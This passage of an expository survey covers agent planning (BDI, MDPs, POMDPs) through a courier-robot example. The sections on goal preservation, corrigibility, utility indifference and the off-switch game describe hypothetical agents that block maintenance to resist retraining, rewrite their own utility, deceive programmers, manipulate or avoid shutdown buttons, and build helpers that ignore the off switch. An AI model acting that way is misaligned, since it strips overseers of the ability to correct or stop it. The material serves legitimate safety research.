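All three also assume that both agents break ties the same way. The assumptions about the BDI agent are demanding. As Simari and Parsons point out, the agent has to pick the best intention before working out how hard each one is to achieve, which helps explain why real BDI agents fall short of the optimum.

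In practice, the algorithm extracts an i-plan by following the policy from the current state until it reaches a local maximum of value. That state becomes the intention, and the actions along the way become the plan. The algorithm assumes each action has its most likely outcome, because otherwise "a tree would result".

A second algorithm turns an i-plan into a policy. If the plan has utility U, the algorithm gives its first action a value of U, its second 2U, its third 3U, and so on. All other actions start at zero. These values serve as rewards that mark a path to the goal. Value iteration, a standard solution method, then works outwards from the path, so that an agent that strays from it has an action for getting back. The agent can use the policy before the calculation finishes, and the policy improves as more states receive values.

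With several i-plans, the algorithm processes them in order and keeps raising the values. Contrary to a fourth proposition, the resulting policy cannot conform to all of them when two plans cross. If the route to room A turns left at a junction and the route to the charger turns right, a policy that depends only on the junction must contradict one of them. The state therefore has to include the active intention.

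Simari and Parsons also acknowledge that the policy describes the agent only at one moment and may be out of date once the agent changes its intention. They can cover every intention by working out what the agent would decide in every state, but this takes at least as much computation as solving the MDP directly.

### Fixed plans when the state is hidden

The argument for the third proposition is the same as for the second, with each belief treated as a state. But a good policy under uncertainty usually branches on what the agent observes, and an i-plan has no branches. Whether the proposition holds depends on how the agent calculates a plan's expected utility.

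Suppose the courier evaluates each plan as a fixed list of actions that it will carry out whatever the readings show. At even odds, "read, read, deliver to A" is worth −2 − 5 = −7, since the courier ignores both readings. The best plan is to return the parcel at once, which is worth 0. That plan doesn't obey the optimal policy, which is to read at even odds.

Simari and Parsons describe another method, which evaluates a plan only along the path the agent expects. If the courier expects every reading to name room A, "read, read, deliver to A" is worth −2 + 8.24 = 6.24. A plan with three readings is worth −3 + 9.54 = 6.54, so the courier prefers it. The optimal policy delivers after two readings of A, so the three-reading plan also fails to obey it. The method overvalues extra readings because it assumes they will all agree.

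The proposition holds if the courier evaluates its plans assuming that it will choose again after every observation. But to do that, it needs the value of every belief it might reach, so it must already have solved the POMDP. Its i-plan is then a single branch of the optimal policy tree. The courier would carry out "read, read, deliver to A" as written only 34% of the time, because that is how often the first two readings both indicate room A. The second proposition has the same weakness whenever an agent sees the outcome of a chance event and should respond to it.

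A collection of plans can match an optimal policy if the agent also has a rule for switching between them. The courier would need only one plan for each lead. Rens and Moodley describe a method by Pereira and colleagues that extracts BDI plans for every contingency from a solved POMDP. The agent then does not need to plan while it runs, but it must store all the plans, and its designers must repeat the process whenever the model changes.

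### An early contest in Tileworld

An optimal policy performs at least as well as a BDI agent, but it can be too hard to compute. In *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent* (2004), Simari and Parsons tested what happens in that case. They used the simplified Tileworld, in which an agent scores by reaching holes before they vanish. An n-by-n grid has n² × 2^(n²) states, because the agent can be in any of n² squares and each square may or may not contain a hole. A 4×4 grid therefore has 1,048,576 states, and a 5×5 grid has 838,860,800, which was about the limit for an exact solution at the time.

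Simari and Parsons approximated the MDP for larger grids. Some versions of the agent tracked only the nearest one, two or three holes. Another used a moving window of four solved 4×4 grids, placed around the agent and overlapping by one row. They compared these versions with a BDI agent that adjusted how often it reconsidered its intentions. They varied how quickly holes appeared and disappeared, with 20 runs for each setting.

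On a 7×7 grid, the approximate MDP agents reached a larger share of the holes than the BDI agent. The best of them, which tracked three holes, outperformed the BDI agent even when the BDI agent could replan without losing any time. On a 20×20 grid, the BDI agent did better. Its lead was large when holes lasted a long time, because it could see the whole grid while the MDP agents' moving window covered only three squares in each direction. When holes vanished very quickly, the two approaches performed similarly.

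Simari and Parsons called their work preliminary and their approximations somewhat crude, and the result is now mainly of historical interest. The MDP agents lost because they needed a policy for every state in advance, and a 20×20 grid has about 10¹²³ states. Later planners often avoid this by searching forward from the agent's current belief while it runs, as McKenney and Ruml's navy ship did. These planners still have trouble looking far ahead. Rens and Moodley consider a depth of more than seven steps impractical for their planner, and seven moves in eight directions give about two million sequences. The experiment is therefore little evidence of how a BDI agent would do against a modern planner on the large grid.

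### A hybrid agent

Forward search makes it possible to put a POMDP planner inside a BDI agent. Rens and Meyer (2015), in *Hybrid POMDP-BDI*, built a first version that pursued one intention at a time, and Rens and Moodley extended it to several. The agent keeps a probability distribution b over states, as in a POMDP. It also has a list of goals, each with a fixed weight W(g) and a satisfaction function σ_g(b) between 0 and 1, which measures how nearly the agent expects to have achieved the goal. Each goal also has a desire level D(g), which grows while the agent neglects it:

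D(g) ← D(g) + W(g)(1 − σ_g(b)) for every goal that is not a current intention.

Suppose the courier is delivering a parcel, and keeping its battery charged has weight 0.3. At a satisfaction level of 0.5, the desire to recharge rises by 0.15 per step. As the battery runs down and satisfaction falls to 0.2, the desire rises by 0.24 per step. Once recharging has the highest desire level, it becomes an intention alongside the delivery, provided the designer has listed the two as compatible.

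The agent drops an intention when progress on it stalls. In the experiments, progress counted as stalled when satisfaction had risen by less than 0.05 per step on average over the last five measurements. A courier stuck at a locked door would give up the delivery for now, and the desire to deliver would start to build up again. The agent normally keeps its last remaining intention, but will exchange a stalled one for an incompatible goal it desires more.

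The planner searches a few steps ahead for the actions with the highest total of

Σ W(g) σ_g(b) − κ(a, b)

where the sum covers the current intentions and κ is the expected cost of the action. One action can serve several intentions at once. The design also includes a library of handwritten policies and of policies from earlier searches, so that the agent need not plan from scratch in a familiar situation.

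The planner's objective changes whenever the intentions do, but fixed rules control these changes, so for the agent as a whole they are changes of subtask. A designer can score the whole agent with any fixed reward function by treating b, the desire levels, the intentions and the recent satisfaction measurements as its internal state. The switching rules are not guaranteed to be optimal for that reward.

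Rens and Moodley tested the agent on a six-by-six grid with twelve items to collect and four corners to visit. Most actions failed 5% of the time. With all the weight on collecting, it collected 11 items in 100 actions, on average over ten trials. With equal weights on all five goals, it visited each corner between 2.2 and 2.5 times but collected only 0.6 items. In a second task, the agent had to keep a battery pack within a voltage range and also charge the batteries. With equal weights, the pack was in range 65.8% of the time when the agent could pursue both goals together and 53.6% when it had to alternate. With most of the weight on charging, alternating did slightly better, at 52% compared with 50%.

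These tests show that the weights steer the agent's behavior. Rens and Moodley didn't compare the hybrid with a plain POMDP agent or a plain BDI agent, and they left the plan library switched off, so the tests don't show that the hybrid outperforms either one.

### Checking BDI programs

A BDI program often describes many policies, because it leaves open choices such as which event to handle first, which plan to use and which intention to advance. *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues) translates such programs into MDPs to find the best and worst of these policies.

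CAN, a language that captures the main features of BDI programming, can be translated into an MDP. Each state of the MDP consists of the events waiting for attention, the agent's beliefs and its partly completed plans. Each rule of the language that could apply next becomes an action, with a separate action for each event, plan or intention the program might select. When the agent does something with an uncertain result, the probabilities of the possible results become transition probabilities. Software called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the highest and lowest probability of success across all the ways of making these choices.

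In one example, a robot must wrap two products and move them to storage before they decay. With a cheap bag, wrapping and moving each fail 30% of the time, and with an expensive bag, each fails 10% of the time. The best strategy wraps the more urgent product first, uses expensive bags for both, and moves them only after wrapping both. Its probability of succeeding with both products is 0.9⁴ = 0.6561. If at least one bag must be cheap, the best probability is 0.9² × 0.7² = 0.3969. The deadlines rule out cheap bags for both. The worst strategy never succeeds with both products, because it misses a deadline.

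The second example uncovered a fault that ordinary testing could easily miss. A rover has to carry out experiments at two sites, and its movements always succeed. Its probability of completing the mission still ranges from 1 under the best strategy to 0 under the worst. It can fail by driving to the first site, switching to the other task before doing the experiment, driving to the second site, and switching back. CAN discards plans that have failed, so the rover eventually has no plan left for moving. When Archibald and colleagues asked for the strategy with the least travel, the model checker returned one that finishes the work at each site before leaving it.

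The translation produces an MDP, not a POMDP, and its states contain the agent's beliefs but no separate record of the facts. The model represents an action's success or failure only as a change in those beliefs. The figure of 0.6561 is therefore the probability that the robot ends up believing it has stored both products, which equals the probability of real success only if its beliefs are accurate. A courier that hands over a parcel after two readings of A and records the job as done would pass this kind of check every time, even though one parcel in seventeen goes to the wrong room. To detect these errors, the model has to pair the program's state with the true state of the building, as the equation for V(s, z) does.

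## Whether an agent would let its own goals change

In the examples so far, the designer wrote the courier's goal-revision rule ρ and the courier followed it. An agent that can rewrite its own software, or keep engineers away from it, has more control over whether its goals change. Suppose the courier's goal is for as many parcels as possible to reach their recipients this week, and the engineers offer it a new goal, "stay charged". The courier expects to make 10 deliveries if it keeps its goal and none if it switches, because it would then sit on its charger, collecting 100 units of charge. It still has the old goal when it chooses, so it compares the outcomes by number of deliveries and turns the offer down.

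Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that this kind of reasoning would give any sufficiently intelligent system a drive to preserve its goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) states the argument mathematically and shows that it depends on how the agent calculates the value of the future.

### Three ways to value the future

In their model, every action affects the world and also sets the policy or utility function that the agent will use from the next step on. Let u and π be the agent's present utility function and policy, and u′ and π′ the ones the action would install. V(π) is the value of all later steps if the agent follows π. The last two columns apply each definition to the courier, without discounting.

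| Value function | Value of an action | Keep the goal | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[u′ + γV(π)] | 10 | 100 |
| Ignorant | E[u + γV(π)] | 10 | 10 |
| Realistic | E[u + γV(π′)] | 10 | 0 |

A *hedonistic* agent judges each future by the goal it will have then. The figure of 100 assumes that the courier acts on its new goal, which amounts to using π′ in place of π. Everitt and colleagues note that their result also holds for that version. The comparison treats a delivery and a unit of charge as equally valuable, so it would reverse if the courier measured charge in full batteries. But an agent that can write any utility function can choose one that gives everything the highest possible score, and Everitt and colleagues prove that this is optimal for a hedonistic agent. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and submits a command setting its utility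 to 1 whatever happens on the board. After that, all it has left to do is stop anyone from changing the setting back.

An *ignorant* agent judges outcomes by its present goal but predicts that it will keep following its present policy however it modifies itself. The ignorant courier therefore expects 10 deliveries whether or not it switches goals. It is indifferent to switching, so it could lose all its deliveries by accident.

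A *realistic* agent judges a change to itself by its present goal and correctly predicts how it would behave afterwards. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs will also be optimal by the original utility function, at least in the situations that actually arise. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its route planner. An earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assumed that an agent modifies itself only for a strict gain, which the newer theorem doesn't require.

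The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do to it. It also doesn't rule out other kinds of tampering. For example, a realistic chess program would keep its goal of earning a high reward, but it might alter the chessboard software to report wins that never happened.

A realistic agent will give up its goal if doing so serves that goal. Suppose the building manager promises that other robots will deliver 20 parcels if the courier agrees to stay on its charger and adopts the new goal. Switching is now worth 20 by the courier's current goal, so it accepts.

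### From keeping a goal to defending it

Everitt and colleagues model only changes that the agent makes to itself, but the same reasoning can lead an agent to resist changes by its engineers. Suppose the engineers will install the charging goal with probability p before the week begins, and the courier can block its maintenance port but would then make one fewer delivery. It makes 9 deliveries if it blocks the port and an expected 10(1 − p) if it doesn't, so it blocks the port if p is above 0.1.

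Telling the courier that it has the wrong goal would not help. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that an agent may know its programmers meant to give it a different goal and still rate a correction poorly, because it judges the correction by the goal it has now. The agent may then have a reason to deceive its programmers. Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with such corrections.

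Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. According to *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to its goals, because the abandoned goal is no longer one of them. This seems right for a goal that lapses, but the argument is weaker when the agent chooses to switch, because the courier evaluates that choice while it still wants to deliver parcels. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to defend the more moderate claim that instrumental rationality biases an agent towards preserving its desires, even if those desires were randomly selected.

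### A goal written for the wrong world

The argument assumes that the present goal assigns a value to every future the agent can foresee. This assumption can fail when the agent replaces its model of the world. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all. Its old goal no longer determines which states are good, so the agent can't keep the goal without translating it into the terms of the new model.

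De Blanc's method looks for a map φ that gives each state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old one. The value of a new state is then the average of the old values:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) U_old(t), summed over old states t.

To find φ, a search program also constructs a map in the other direction. It adjusts both maps until each model predicts the other's state changes and observations as closely as possible. It measures the mismatch with Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

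In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map the program found in ten runs matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. The new middle cell corresponds to the old second or third cell, with a probability of about one half each. The right end therefore still has a value of 1 and every other cell 0, as most people would expect.

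The right translation is less clear for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, the same map would give the new fourth cell a value of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. The old goal doesn't determine whether this is correct, because it was defined only for a corridor with four cells.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too computationally demanding for large models. It also requires the agent's sensors and actions to stay the same. An agent could avoid the crisis if its goal were about its observations, which do not depend on its model, but de Blanc objects that observations are only a proxy for what the designers want to happen in the world.

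### Paying the agent to be indifferent

Another approach is to alter the utility function so that the agent gains nothing by preventing a change to its goals. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A capable AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person, so Armstrong considered how to make it indifferent to the detonation.

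Soares and colleagues examine a version with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Let N be the agent's normal utility function and S the one it should follow after a press. For the courier, N counts deliveries and S counts units of charge, since a press means it should stop work and stay on its charger.

Suppose the courier simply uses N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does. It expects 10 without a press and 100 with one, so it will try to get the button pressed, if necessary by misbehaving. If S instead gave 1 for a full battery, the courier would try to prevent a press. Utility indifference adds a correction f, which depends on the agent's first action a:

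- without a press, U = N;
- after a press, U = S + f(a), where f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a].

Here f is 10 − 100 = −90, so both cases are worth 10, and the courier will not give up any part of a delivery to change the chance of a press. After a press, f is a constant and can't affect the courier's choice, so the courier goes to its charger as instructed.

However, Soares and colleagues prove that before a press this agent behaves exactly like one that maximises N and is certain that nobody will press the button. It therefore has no reason to make anything else obey the button. Suppose the courier programs a helper robot, and making the helper respond to the button would mean 0.01 fewer deliveries. The courier leaves that feature out, because any loss under S from a helper that keeps driving after a press is offset by an equal rise in f.

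The agent may also press its own button to avoid bad news. In an example from Soares and colleagues, N gives 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5, but the agent can instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, an unpressed button means the coin landed heads, so E[N | no press] is 10, and the correction raises the value of the tails case to 10 as well. An agent that can't reach its button might threaten to do damage after bad luck so that the programmers press the button.

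Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem. They are less hopeful about the disobedient helper, because the compensation that causes that problem is central to the method. S is also hard to write, because a robot in the middle of a building project could endanger people by stopping at once, and an orderly shutdown could take days.

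Other utility functions may have the same difficulties. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents satisfying some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so.

### An agent unsure what its principal wants

A designer can instead give the courier the fixed goal of doing what its sender wants and leave it uncertain what that is. The sender's wishes are then a hidden variable, and a decision to switch the courier off is evidence about them. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that can act at once and bypass the switch, turn itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to allow it.

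Suppose the courier is considering leaving a parcel with a neighbour. For the sender, this is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Turning off is worth 0.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Waiting for a sender who knows the answer is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting is better by 4, because the sender prevents a loss of 10 in 40% of cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human always decides correctly, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This benefit requires the human's decision to depend on the action's value. If a random fault switched the courier off half the time instead, waiting would be worth only 1.

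Now suppose the sender makes the wrong decision with probability e. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10e, or 5 with a 10% error rate and 4 with a 20% error rate. At 40% it is no better than acting at once. If q is the courier's probability that the action is good, and q is at least one half, the advantage of waiting is

10(1 − q − e).

The courier gains by waiting only if the sender is less likely to be wrong than the courier is. A courier that is 99% sure would defer only to a sender who errs less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car knows what it should do and the toddler can't be relied on to correct it. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also consider humans who reason imperfectly and find that the agent will leave the switch alone only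 if it is uncertain about the human's utility.

Making the courier more doubtful than the evidence warrants would strengthen its reason to wait but make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating the uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### When the human sees less

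The advantage of waiting also shrinks if the sender reasons perfectly but lacks information. Suppose the sender knows the neighbour with probability k and otherwise knows only what the courier knows. An uninformed sender would approve the action because its expected value is 2, so waiting is worth 6k + 2(1 − k) = 2 + 4k. The advantage is 4k, which is 2 when k = 1/2 and zero when k = 0.

Waiting can be worse than acting if the agent also has information that the human lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

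| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user should allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, for an average result of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and waits only with the newer code. So the best assistant sometimes acts without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational and shares its interests.

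Garber and colleagues prove that if one party knows everything relevant that the other knows, that party can make the decision alone. When each knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make the best assistant defer less often, though it never worsens the result they can achieve together.

All of this assumes that the agent values what it would learn by waiting. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, objects that an agent might not value learning, or might not be certain to learn the human's actual preferences. The agent might also have a better source of information, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the courier could disable its switch and read the sender's messages before deciding. If the messages settled the question, this would be worth 6, while waiting for a sender who errs 10% of the time is worth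 5. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related result by Milli and colleagues, in which an agent that infers an imperfectly rational human's preferences can serve that person better than one that follows orders literally.

Even when the courier defers, its underlying goal stays the same. It lets the sender stop it because it wants to do what the sender wants. If the engineers decide that its method of working out those wishes is faulty and try to replace it, the courier may resist for the same reason it refused the charging goal. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that maximises people's internal satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. The agent would be eager to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

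### Certifying that a program will keep its goal

Engineers who can't rely on correcting an agent later want to know in advance whether it will keep the goal they gave it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will keep its goal. The proof uses the *halting problem*, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which Alan Turing showed no algorithm can solve for all programs.

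1. Take any program P and any input x.
2. Build a courier that delivers parcels while it simulates P on x in the background, one instruction per step. If the simulation halts, the courier switches permanently to staying charged.
3. This courier keeps its delivery goal forever exactly when P never halts on x.
4. A checker that always gave a correct answer about such couriers would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

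Combining several checkers doesn't help, because the combination is itself an algorithm.

The proof depends on there being no limit on the number of steps, since P may still halt on the next step even if the courier has kept its goal for a million. For any fixed number of steps, engineers can run the courier and see whether its goal changes. This works under the theorem's assumptions that the courier is deterministic, every step finishes and the environment is fixed. In a real building, nobody knows in advance what the courier will observe. With two possible readings per step, 100 steps give about 10³⁰ different histories, too many to check them all by simulation in practice.

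The theorem also covers only classes of programs that include a simulator like this courier for every P, which requires unlimited memory. The six-state controller that counts badge readings can't simulate arbitrary programs, and an engineer can inspect it completely. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes that a fixed finite system can always be checked in principle, but that doing so can take an impractical amount of computation. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property that holds now will survive an agent's next modification of itself.

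Neither result rules out a proof about a particular design. Everitt and colleagues gave such a proof for realistic agents, and it covers self-modification over an unlimited future. But it applies to an idealised agent that chooses perfectly and foresees the effects of every change, so engineers would still have to show that their program is close enough to that ideal.

Checking an agent after the fact can be difficult too. Li and colleagues describe a coding agent that should update one service but reaches it through an alias, a stand-in name. If the alias points to a different service, the agent works on the wrong target, but its log can look the same as if it had worked on the right one. A monitor that reads only the log can't tell the two cases apart without outside information about what the alias refers to.

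Li and colleagues recommend bringing in such information at checkpoints during the run and before any action the agent can't undo. If each unit of work is correct with probability at least p, given that the earlier ones were, then n units are all correct with probability at least pⁿ. With p = 0.95, this lower bound first falls below one half at 14 units.

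## Inferring what other agents believe and want

Suppose the courier shares its building with another company's robot, and the passage to room B is too narrow for both. To avoid a jam, the courier has to predict where the other robot is going, which depends on what that robot believes and wants. An engineer might look for the robot's goal in its source code, but the courier sees only what the robot does and has to infer its beliefs and goals from that.

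### States that include other agents

In an ordinary POMDP, the designer can represent the second robot only as noise in the transition probabilities. The passage is blocked, say, 10% of the time, regardless of how the second robot has behaved so far. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) instead includes a model of the other agent in the state. In its *interactive POMDP*, a state is a pair (s, m), where s describes the physical surroundings and m is one possible model of the other agent. The belief state is a probability distribution over these pairs.

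A model of another agent can be as simple as a finite-state controller or a rule that gives every action the same probability. An *intentional* model contains the other agent's belief state, actions, observations and reward function, and assumes that the agent acts optimally given these. Its belief state can include beliefs about the first agent, so the courier can represent what the second robot expects the courier to do.

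Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that no agent can observe or change another agent's model directly, so the courier can affect the second robot's beliefs only by doing something the other robot can observe, such as parking in the passage.

After each step, agent i updates its belief about the surroundings and about agent j together:

b′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ b(s, m) Pr(aⱼ | m) T(s, a, s′) Oᵢ(s′, a, oᵢ) Oⱼ(s′, a, oⱼ) [m, aⱼ and oⱼ lead to m′]

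Here a is the pair of actions the agents took, and the sum runs over the old states s, the old models m, and j's possible actions and observations. The bracket is 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. Agent i works out what j would do under each model and predicts how the two actions together change the surroundings. Agent i then updates the belief inside the model for every observation that j might have received. The remaining steps are the same as in a single agent's update.

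### Two agents and a tiger

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a two-agent version of the tiger game. Both agents face the same pair of doors, with the same rewards and the same 85% accuracy in hearing which door the growl comes from as in the original game. Each agent also hears a creak from the left, a creak from the right or silence, which indicates with 90% accuracy what the other agent did. Neither agent's action directly affects the other's reward, but if either opens a door, the tiger's position is redrawn at random for the next step, so earlier growls no longer indicate where it is.

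Suppose agent i doesn't know where the tiger is, and knows that j doesn't know either. It can then predict that j will listen, and that j's probability for "tiger on the left" will become 0.85 or 0.15. Agent i listens as well, and hears a growl from the left and no creak. It now holds this belief:

| | j gives "left" 0.85 | j gives "left" 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger on the left | 0.7225 | 0.1275 |
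| Tiger on the right | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |

Agent i is 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, and 74.5% sure that j also thinks so.

To measure the benefit of this extra level, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared it with an ordinary POMDP that treats j as noise. Agent i started with no information about j's beliefs, so it considered every probability that j might assign to the tiger being behind the left door equally likely. With one step left, j opens a door only if it is at least 90% sure that the tiger is behind the other one, so i expects j to open each door with probability 0.1 and listen with probability 0.8. The noise model uses these figures at every step. With three steps to go, an agent that models j and hears a growl from the left and then silence can predict j's next action much more sharply, expecting j to listen with probability 0.966, open the right door with probability 0.025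 and open the left door with probability 0.009.

The two methods have the same value with one step left. With two steps left, modelling j is more valuable because i can allow for j behaving differently when j has time to listen again. The advantage grows with three steps because i also benefits from tracking j's beliefs. It can then infer from a creak that the tiger has probably moved and that j, having lost its information, will not open a door in the next two steps. Two growls from the same side are enough for i to open the other door, even if i was fairly sure at first that the tiger was behind it.

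In this example, agent i knows j's reward function, hearing and time horizon, and is uncertain only about j's belief. The courier would rarely know that much about a stranger.

### Where the nesting stops

If the courier models the second robot's beliefs about the courier, those beliefs may include the courier's beliefs about the second robot, and so on without end. In general, a program can only approximate the update for infinitely nested beliefs. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore build the models from the bottom up. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical surroundings and treats other agents as noise, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of the other agent, a level-2 agent has beliefs about models up to level 1, and so on.

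If an agent considers M models at each level, solving its problem at level l requires solving on the order of Mˡ POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is roughly 10 POMDPs at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3. Even a single POMDP can be too hard to solve.

The cut-off also limits the agent's performance. A level-1 courier might give way at the passage because it expects the second robot to drive on regardless. If the second robot is level-2, it can foresee this and exploit it, and the courier has no model that would explain the other's behaviour. Adding levels does not remove the problem entirely, since perfect prediction would require each agent to contain a model of the other agent modelling it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the impossibility of perfect prediction to the halting problem.

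### Planning run backwards

When the courier does not know the second robot's goal, it can try to infer the goal from the robot's movements. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that people understand one another in this way. A planner takes a goal and works out which actions serve it. An observer can run the planner for each possible goal, check how well the results fit what the agent did, and apply Bayes' rule:

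Pr(goal | actions) ∝ Pr(actions | goal) × Pr(goal)

The observer has to allow for mistakes by the agent, because otherwise a single wasted step would rule out the true goal. Baker and colleagues assume that the agent usually picks the best action. In their *softmax* rule, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value and a larger β means fewer mistakes.

Suppose the second robot is in a corridor, with room A five steps to the west and room B five steps to the east. At each step it can go west, go east or stay, and every step gives a reward of −1 until it arrives. If it wants to reach B, going east is worth 1 more than staying and 2 more than going west. With β = 1, it goes east with probability 0.665, stays with probability 0.245 and goes west with probability 0.090. If it wants to reach A, the probabilities for east and west swap. Each move east therefore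 multiplies the odds that it wants B rather than A by e², or about 7.4, and each move west divides them by e².

The table shows the probability of B, starting from even odds. In the last column, the observer assumes that the robot switches to the other goal with probability 0.1 before every move after the first.

| Moves so far | Goal fixed | Goal may change |
|---|---|---|
| east | 0.88 | 0.88 |
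| east, east | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| east, east, west | 0.88 | 0.49 |

An observer can infer a changing goal with the same belief update the courier uses, treating the goal as the hidden state. After the robot's third move, one observer thinks it made a mistake, and the other thinks it may well have changed its goal. Both saw the same three moves and disagree only because they started with different assumptions about goals.

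Baker and colleagues tested models with different assumptions about goals, including goals that can change and goals with subgoals. In three experiments, people watched animated figures move through simple mazes. They judged a figure's goal while it was moving, judged it in retrospect, or predicted what the figure would do next. Their answers fitted approximately rational inference of this kind, and participants seemed to consider different types of goal depending on the situation. The mazes were far simpler than everyday life, and the models assumed that the figure could see the whole maze, so it never acted on a false belief.

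### Another goal or another belief

False beliefs make the problem much harder. Suppose the second robot carries a parcel either for Ana, who normally works in room A, or for Ben, who works in room B. If it heads for room B, it may want to reach Ben, or it may want to reach Ana and believe she has moved.

Suppose the courier initially thinks that either recipient is equally likely. It also thinks that, if the parcel is for Ana, there is a 10% chance that the robot believes she is in room B. Each move east is evidence against the explanation that the parcel is for Ana and the robot believes she is in room A. The other two explanations, that the parcel is for Ben or that it is for Ana and the robot believes she is in room B, predict exactly the same moves, so their relative odds stay at 0.5 to 0.05. The probability that the parcel is for Ben therefore approaches 0.91 but never exceeds it. This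 limit depends only on the courier's starting assumptions. If the chance of the mistaken belief were 50%, the limit would be 0.67.

Levine points out that this is a general problem. Without further assumptions, an observer can't recover both an agent's goal and its model of the world from behaviour, because many combinations of goal and model produce the same behaviour.

The courier could learn more by intervening, for example by sending the second robot a message that Ana is in room A and seeing whether the robot turns round. This test works only if the robot believes the message and takes it as information about Ana, not as a hint about where its owner now wants the parcel to go.

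### Why simplicity does not settle preferences

An agent can also act against its own goals because it plans badly. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat all such failings together, including false beliefs, forgetfulness and short-sightedness. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer who knows the person's policy π has to find a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

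Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any reward function R and policy π, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. One example is the planner that produces π whatever the reward. Observing more behavior can't narrow down the reward function, since the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every state.

Ambiguity about what a person wants could lead a helper to make serious errors. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about corrupted rewards to a helper that tries to serve the person. They show that whatever policy the helper follows, there is a reward function, consistent with the person's behaviour, under which the policy falls short of the optimum by at least half the largest shortfall possible for any policy and any reward function.

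The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, but three absurd explanations of the second robot are very simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| does the same thing whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the robot in fact does, 0 for anything else |
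| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the robot in fact does, 0 for anything else |

The argument has three steps.

1. Given any pair that fits, a short program can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Given the policy, short programs can construct each of the pairs in the table. These are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
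3. A pair that matches human judgements about what a person wants, and about where that person goes wrong, is more complex than these.

The robot's behavior also has an opposite explanation that is about as complex as the sensible one. A robot that wants to thwart Ben and plans correspondingly badly would behave the same way as one that wants to help him and plans fairly well.

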